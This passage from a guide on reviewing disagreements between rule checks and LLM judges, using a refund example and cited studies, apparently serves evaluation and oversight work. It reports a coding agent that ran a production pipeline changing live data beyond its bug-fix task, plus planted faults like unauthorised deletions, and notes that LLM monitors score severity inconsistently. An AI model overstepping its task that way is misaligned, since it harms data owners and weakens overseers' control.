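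In the manipulation test, the tester should remove the pressure from a message but keep any relevant facts. For example, if the customer wrote that the parcel came a week late, the tester should keep that claim in neutral words. If the verdict changes only when the pressure is removed, that is good evidence that the wording swayed the judge, but not that the customer meant to deceive anyone.

One disagreement can have several causes. For example, an outdated rule might flag a refund that the judge passed only because it misread the date. The reviewer should record both causes, since fixing the rule would hide the judge's mistake.

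### Grouping by rule and pattern

The easiest first step is to sort the disagreements by the rule that fired, the direction of the disagreement, and any recurring feature, such as a product, a courier or a phrase. Suppose 90 of the 250 rule-only flags concern parcels that arrived late. A reviewer reads ten of them and finds that the rule counted from the purchase date each time, while the judge counted from delivery. One decision about the policy may then settle most of the group. But about a quarter of the group could still have a different cause, so the reviewer shouldn't close the other 80 cases unread if the sums are large.

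Support sessions often open with the same question. Jiang and colleagues found only 927 distinct opening questions in 1,229 sessions, and users had asked one of them 33 times. When the researchers grouped sessions by question, the five largest groups with a possible failure accounted for 106 sessions. A support team could review those groups first and avoid treating each repeat of a question as a separate fault.

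Grouping works best if the log identifies the rule behind each decision. In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) designed a system that records every approval in an AI workflow, along with the evidence and the rule that led to it. They tested it on records of past decisions, including a machine translation set in which some rules let a text skip human review. Using the log, they traced the added disagreement in that set to one overly broad rule. They treat disagreement as a stand-in for the outcome of a review, not as a measure of correctness.

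The direction of disagreement can also point to a bad rule. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 Reddit communities. About one in seven actions belonged to a case where moderators took opposite actions, and nearly half of those were in cases that involved a bot, such as a word filter. In 93% of the cases where a bot acted first and a human acted last, the human approved something the bot had removed.

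That result is partly due to how a dispute is defined. A dispute requires opposite actions, and bots rarely approve anything, so nearly every dispute that a bot starts is a removal followed by an approval. The 93% therefore doesn't measure how often bot removals were wrong. But if moderators keep reversing one filter's removals, that filter is worth checking.

In Jiang and colleagues' data, the rules and the LLM judge gave different diagnoses for 354 of 2,169 answers (16.3%). In the largest group (59 answers), the rules attributed a failure to the assistant's model and the judge found no failure. In the next largest (45 answers), the rules found no cause and the judge diagnosed missing documentation. Many of those 45 disagreements probably arose because the judge could search the documentation and so had different information. Neither was reliable enough to trust automatically. On 98 answers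 labelled by experts, only the judge was right in ten cases and only the rules in seven.

### Ranking by possible harm

When only the rule flags a refund, the company has already paid money it may not get back. When only the judge flags one, the company has refused a refund that may be valid, but it can still pay if a reviewer reaches the case soon.

Reviewers can roughly rank disagreements by multiplying the chance that the judge was wrong by the loss if it was. In the refund example, the judge is wrong on 20% of rule-only flags and 70% of model-only flags. A $2,000 refund that only the rule flagged has an expected loss of 0.2 × $2,000 = $400. A $40 refund that only the judge flagged has an expected loss of 0.7 × $40 = $28, plus the harm of annoying a customer. The large refund should come first, even though the judge was probably right about it.

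Harm by an AI agent often can't be measured in money, so a reviewer may need a severity score instead. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested 16 LLMs by having them score 2,904 coding sessions from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm). The researchers had inserted faults into the sessions, such as exposed passwords and unauthorised deletions. A scale suits a review queue because the team can pick the worst 50 cases or move the threshold without changing the monitor.

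The models used the severity scale very differently. In one session, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, which changed live data. The reference severity was 8. GPT-5.5 gave it 7, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 2 even though it correctly identified the violation. In another session, the agent saved a website token that was public by design. The reference severity was 2, but GPT-5.4 Nano gave it 8. The reference scores came from a more elaborate series of LLM reviews, so they aren't fully independent.

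A team that sends everything above 7 to a reviewer would therefore get a different queue from each model. It should score every case with the same model, or average the scores of several. In Apollo Research's tests, averaging scores from different providers' models worked better than running one model repeatedly. The judge that passed a case is a poor choice for scoring it, because whatever led it to pass the case may also lead it to give a low score.

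Reviewers should spend some of their time on disagreements picked at random from the bottom of the ranking. Otherwise they would not learn what causes low-ranked disagreements, and the 20% and 70% in the calculation would soon be out of date.

### Running both sides again on the same input

Before deciding whether the rule or the judge was right, the reviewer can rerun both on the saved case. It helps to rerun the judge on its original input first. If the verdict changes, random variation is part of the explanation. The reviewer then gives the rule and the judge the same full record. If the judge's verdict changes only at this point, and does so consistently, the original input probably lacked information the judge needed.

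If the rules and the judge still disagree, the next step is to find where the judge's reasoning went wrong. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) shows a way to do this with poker. An LLM player had to write down its equity (its estimated share of the pot, given its cards), the pot odds (the amount needed to stay in, as a share of the pot once that amount is added), a rule for comparing them, and its decision. A program simulated the hand 500 times to estimate the true equity and applied a similar rule. When the player and the program chose different actions, Wang could check each line separately.

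| Source of the player's error | Claude Haiku 4.5 (653 errors) | DeepSeek-Reasoner (466 errors) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong inputs | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Rule misapplied to plausible inputs | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline decision | 28.8% | 40.1% |

In one misapplication, Haiku estimated its equity at 42% and the pot odds at 16.7%. It had just written down the rule to raise if equity exceeded the pot odds by more than 5 points, but it only called, because the hand seemed marginal. Haiku was too cautious in 99.5% of its 218 misapplications. A model that couldn't compare two numbers would make mistakes in both directions, so the pattern suggests a habit of hedging. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

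An "error" here means a departure from the program's choice, and the program uses a simplified strategy that a good player might reject. The misapplications are stronger evidence because they contradict the player's own rule. The proportions won't carry over to refunds, since they differed a lot even between two models playing the same game, but the same method could be used. A refund judge could list the purchase date, the request date, the limit and any exception before its verdict. A wrong date would point to the input or to how the judge read it, while correct dates with the wrong verdict would point to a misapplied rule. These problems need different repairs, since telling a model to follow the rule more strictly won't correct a wrong date.

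The software that reads the verdict can itself create disagreements. When Wang used a program to pick the decision out of Haiku's free text, the stated decision seemed to contradict the action in 26.4% of cases. When the decision had its own labelled line, the figure was 0.7%. The free text often mentioned several possible actions, and the program picked the wrong one.

Sometimes the rule and the model both read the record correctly but disagree because they apply different criteria. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) scored twelve LLMs' answers to questions on Indian financial regulation, once with a text-matching rule and once with an LLM judge. The rule can reject "19,000 crore" when the answer key has "Rs. 19,000 crore". DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B came last under the rule, but the judge accepted 93.9% of its answers that the rule had marked wrong.

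Pall treats neither score as the correct one. A company whose software can read only one format needs the rule's score, while a company that wants to know whether the model understands the regulation needs the judge's. The judge may also have been lenient and accepted some wrong answers. The only way to tell these explanations apart is to read the answers. Pall did this for eight numerical questions where the rule had marked two people's answers as different, and found the answers equivalent in all eight.

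### Adjudicating without knowing which side said what

A person has to settle the disagreements that remain. The reviewer should record a verdict after seeing only the case and the current policy, as the labellers did in Im's study, and only then see the two sides' reasons. Hiding which side gave each reason isn't enough, because a reason such as "36 days, limit 30" obviously comes from a program. If the reviewer changes their mind after seeing the reasons, the log should keep the original verdict.

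*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) used a similar order for disputed cases of hallucination, where a model states something its source doesn't support. Two people judged each case separately, then looked at the original label, the LLMs' predictions and each other's decisions, and discussed them. This second step can correct an oversight, but it also exposes the reviewers to the verdicts they are supposed to check. Jiang and colleagues showed their experts the rule's diagnosis and the judge's assessment from the start, and let them accept or correct the diagnosis. That is quicker, but it may have made the experts more likely to accept what they were shown.

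Reviewers also need a "can't tell" option. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a person who didn't know which judge had given which verdict examined 69 disagreements between the judge model JEV and GPT-6. They sided with GPT-6 on 57, with JEV on one, and with neither on the other 11. If the form had forced a choice, those 11 would have been counted as evidence for one judge or the other.

The protocol for that experiment called for a second human reviewer, but the researchers used an LLM, Claude Fable 5.1, instead and left the final decision to people. They warn that the LLM may fail in the same ways as the judges it was checking.

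However, a stronger LLM doesn't always agree with the judges. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a panel of LLM judges and a human grader disagreed on 121 of 1,000 proofs. GPT-5.5 regraded 40 of these without seeing either verdict, and agreed with the human on 22 and the judges on 18. The nearly even split could mean that the proofs were hard to grade, or that the human or GPT-5.5 was often wrong. An LLM can help sort such a queue, but a person still has to decide the important cases.

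It also helps if the queue includes some cases on which the rule and the judge agreed. Otherwise the reviewer knows that either the rule or the judge flagged each case, and may start looking for a violation in every one.

### When the policy supports both verdicts

In some disagreements, neither side is wrong. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026), O'Herlihy and Català, who both work at Reddit, studied more than 193,000 decisions by a moderation model. A second LLM checked whether the written rules could justify each decision. In a sample with many contested cases, it classified the model's decision as an error in 1,311 of 6,760 disagreements with human moderators (19.4%) and as defensible in the other 80.6%. In a representative sample, about 80% of the model's approvals of posts that moderators had removed were also defensible, though these would normally count as misses.

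This doesn't mean that the model was right 80% of the time. A removal needs a rule that forbids the post, so an approval is easy to defend whenever no such rule exists. The 80% also includes cases where moderators applied unwritten norms or knew the context, and cases where the rules were ambiguous. The auditor was a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and its assessments correlated at 0.66 with people's ratings, but on only 30 cases. The result is still a good reason not to count every disagreement with a past human decision as a model error.

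Before blaming the policy, a reviewer should check that the judge received all of it. O'Herlihy and Català audited the same 37,286 decisions with three versions of one community's rules. When the auditor had only the rule titles, it found that the opposite decision was also possible in 18.2% of cases. Adding short descriptions and examples reduced this to 8.8%, and the full text, with its exceptions, reduced it to 7.4%. For removals, the share fell from 32.0% to 10.2%. Most of the overall reduction came from the short descriptions and examples, which a refund company could write in an afternoon.

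Repeating the audit seems useful for finding borderline cases, though it is a poor way to find errors that a model makes consistently. O'Herlihy and Català ran their auditor 1,000 times on each of 100 contested decisions. For 44 of them, the auditor found the decision indefensible in more than 10% but fewer than 90% of the runs. Half of the 100 were included because the auditor had already given conflicting verdicts on them, so the 44% figure is weak evidence about ordinary cases.

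A policy can also contradict itself. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) gave twelve leading LLMs more than 300,000 scenarios in which two values conflict. Violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as common in the scenarios where the models disagreed most, so disagreement helps show where such a document needs work.

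Disagreement between models is only indirect evidence that a specification contradicts itself, as Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*. Models may disagree because their training differs, and if they all resolve a contradiction in the same way, there is no disagreement. Xie and colleagues therefore examined the text itself, dividing the Model Spec into 405 rules and having an LLM look for conflicting pairs. For each pair, the LLM had to describe a situation in which both rules apply, explain why no response could satisfy both, and show that nothing else in the document resolves the conflict.

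The LLM reported 13 conflicts. Two reviewers judged each one, at first separately, and confirmed five. In one confirmed conflict, a developer wants a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" for software that will process it automatically. One rule requires the translation without comment, and another requires the model to point out a false premise. When the researchers no longer required a detailed argument, the same LLM reported 221 conflicts, of which only three were real.

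A rule and a model can disagree because the policy they apply contradicts itself. Suppose one clause of a refund policy limits refunds to 30 days and another promises a refund for any item with a hidden defect. Both clauses apply to a customer who discovers a defect on day 40. If the rule enforces the time limit and the model follows the promise, they will keep disagreeing about such cases. Somebody at the company has to decide which clause takes precedence, because changing the rule or the model can't settle that question.

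### Repairing the cause without copying the model

Reviewers should record the cause of each disagreement, the evidence for it, and who has to fix it. Cases that nobody can explain should stay under "unknown". Each repair needs to be tested separately, because a change that fixes the reviewed cases may break others.

Jiang and colleagues tested changes to their rules and prompts against 150 answers that experts had diagnosed. For each change, they listed in advance which cases should improve and which should stay the same. They accepted three changes and rejected nine. Agreement with the experts rose from 108 of the 150 answers to 123. On the 52 answers not used to design the changes, it rose from 35 to 40.

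A gain of five correct answers out of 52 is modest and could be due to chance. When the researchers edited a prompt without altering its meaning, 9 of 171 diagnoses changed in one run and 11 in another, and only two of those changes occurred in both runs. The rejected prompt changes had mostly told the judge to reach a different conclusion without giving it new evidence.

If a team selects cases because they went wrong, those cases will tend to look better the next time, even if nobody has fixed anything. When a judge's verdicts vary, some of its errors happened by chance and will disappear when it runs again. The team should therefore rerun both the old and new versions on the same cases, instead of comparing the new version with the original log.

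When every existing rule has missed a fault, an LLM can help write a new rule. Glock and colleagues gave an LLM a faulty record and had it draft rules to catch the fault. Their software discards any draft that doesn't run or doesn't catch the fault it came from. It then tests the remaining rules on other records and keeps a small set that catches as many faults as possible.

A rule based on one example is often too narrow. If somebody entered an Austrian postal code as "A-1220" instead of "1220", the LLM might write a rule against codes that start with "A-", which catches "A-4020" but not "A6020". When Glock and colleagues allowed no false alarms, the final sets of rules caught at least half of the faulty records in four of five collections. On the fifth, a collection of tax records, accepting six false alarms raised the share caught to 99.6%. On flight records, a similar relaxation caught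 only about 9% more and produced many more false alarms, so a company has to measure this tradeoff on its own data.

If the rule is edited until it passes everything the judge passes, disagreement falls, but the rule can no longer expose the judge's misses. Suppose a programmer does this to the refund rule by adding exceptions. All 250 rule-only flags disappear, and the disagreement rate falls from 4% to 1.5%. The rule's error rate also falls, from 3.15% to 1.65%, because it loses 200 false alarms and gains only 50 misses. But those 50 misses are violations that only the rule had caught, so the number of violations that both sides pass rises from 60 to 110.

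The programmer should add an exception only if the policy or an adjudicated case supports it. Bindschaedler and colleagues set a similar standard for rules that let a case skip human review. Each rule must state which cases it covers, which failures it doesn't check for, and how to reverse it. A long record of agreement with reviewers is not enough on its own. After a rule changes, the old labels may need to change too, so the protocol in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a study of how agents respond to false accusations, requires experts to relabel the affected cases.

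### Auditing the cases on which both sides agree

The 60 violations that both the rule and the judge pass never enter the review queue. If the company corrects the 400 disagreements and assumes that every agreement is right, it will count 195 violations a day instead of 245. It will also conclude that the judge catches 145 of the 195, or 74%, when the true figure is 55%. The rule will seem to catch 77%, when it actually catches 57%.

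Medical researchers call this shortcut discrepancy analysis. Patients whose results on two tests differ take a third test, and everyone else's results are accepted without one. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to assess tests without a perfect reference, notes that experts typically advise against it because it produces biased estimates. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* describes a related problem in cancer screening, where the size of the bias depends partly on how often two tests miss the same case.

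Some researchers use a third test more cautiously. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a third test of 86 disputed results agreed with the new test on 55 and the established test on 31. The researchers reported these figures but didn't reclassify any results, because the third test has its own weaknesses and they had used it only on disputed samples.

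The remedy is to review a random sample of the agreements as well, and it has to be a large one. With 60 violations in 9,500 refunds, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains none is about

(1 − 60 / 9,500)³⁰⁰ ≈ 15%.

The company would need to review about 470 refunds to have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation.

Suppose reviewers can handle 100 refunds a day, and the company divides ten days of reviews among the four groups. On average, it would find roughly the numbers below.

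| Verdicts | Refunds in ten days | Reviewed at random | Violations found | Estimated violations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both flag | 1,000 | 50 | 45 | 900 |
| Rule-only flag | 2,500 | 100 | 20 | 500 |
| Model-only flag | 1,500 | 100 | 30 | 450 |
| Both pass | 95,000 | 750 | 5 | 633 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 2,483 |

The reviewers found violations in 10% of the refunds they read, but that isn't the overall rate, because they read a much larger share of the flagged refunds than of the others. Each group needs its own weight. If a group contains *N* refunds and reviewers find *v* violations among the *n* they read, the estimate for the group is

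*N* × *v* / *n*.

Each violation in the "both pass" sample therefore stands for about 127 refunds, and each one among the model-only flags stands for 15. The estimated total is 2,483 violations in ten days, or 2.5% of refunds, close to the true 2,450.

The same table gives the judge's error rate. The judge missed an estimated 500 + 633 = 1,133 violations. It also raised 100 false alarms among the refunds that both sides flagged and 1,050 among the model-only flags. That makes 2,283 errors in 100,000 refunds, or 2.28%. The true error rate is 2.25%.

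A real sample would rarely come this close. With five violations found in 750 reviews, the true number of violations that both the rules and the model pass could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 150 a day. This group gets three quarters of the reviews because it accounts for more than four fifths of the variance in the estimated total. However, those 750 reviews turn up only five violations, while 100 reviews of rule-only flags turn up 20. A company that mainly wants to stop bad refunds would divide the reviews differently from one that wants to know its error rate.

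The company can also review large refunds more often than small ones, as long as it selects at random within each group and records each group's odds of selection. If reviewers read one in 20 refunds above $500 and one in 200 of the rest, each violation they find counts as 20 among the large refunds and as 200 among the others. Reviewers who pick whatever looks suspicious may find more violations, but the company can't calculate a violation rate from them.

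Reviewers' mistakes matter most here. If reviewers wrongly label 1% of acceptable refunds as violations, a sample of 750 will contain seven or eight false violations, more than the five real ones. A second person should confirm every violation in this group before anyone multiplies the count by 127.

Fault injection can also reveal shared errors. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of finding errors in medical text, sent 834 sections to adjudicators. About 95% were sent because people, or a person and an LLM judge, had disagreed. Another 35 contained errors that the study had planted and everyone had missed. A refund company could likewise add invented refunds with known violations to the stream and count how many both the rules and the model pass. This finds shared errors faster than random sampling, but only the kinds that somebody thought to plant.

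Both sides can agree and still be wrong. In about 6% of the Reddit decisions that O'Herlihy and Català studied, the model and the human moderator agreed, but the auditor found no written rule that could justify the decision. When an audit finds a case like this, the reviewer should look for its cause with the same tests used for a disagreement. The result is often more useful than that of investigating a disagreement, because it can lead to a rule for a problem that both sides were missing.
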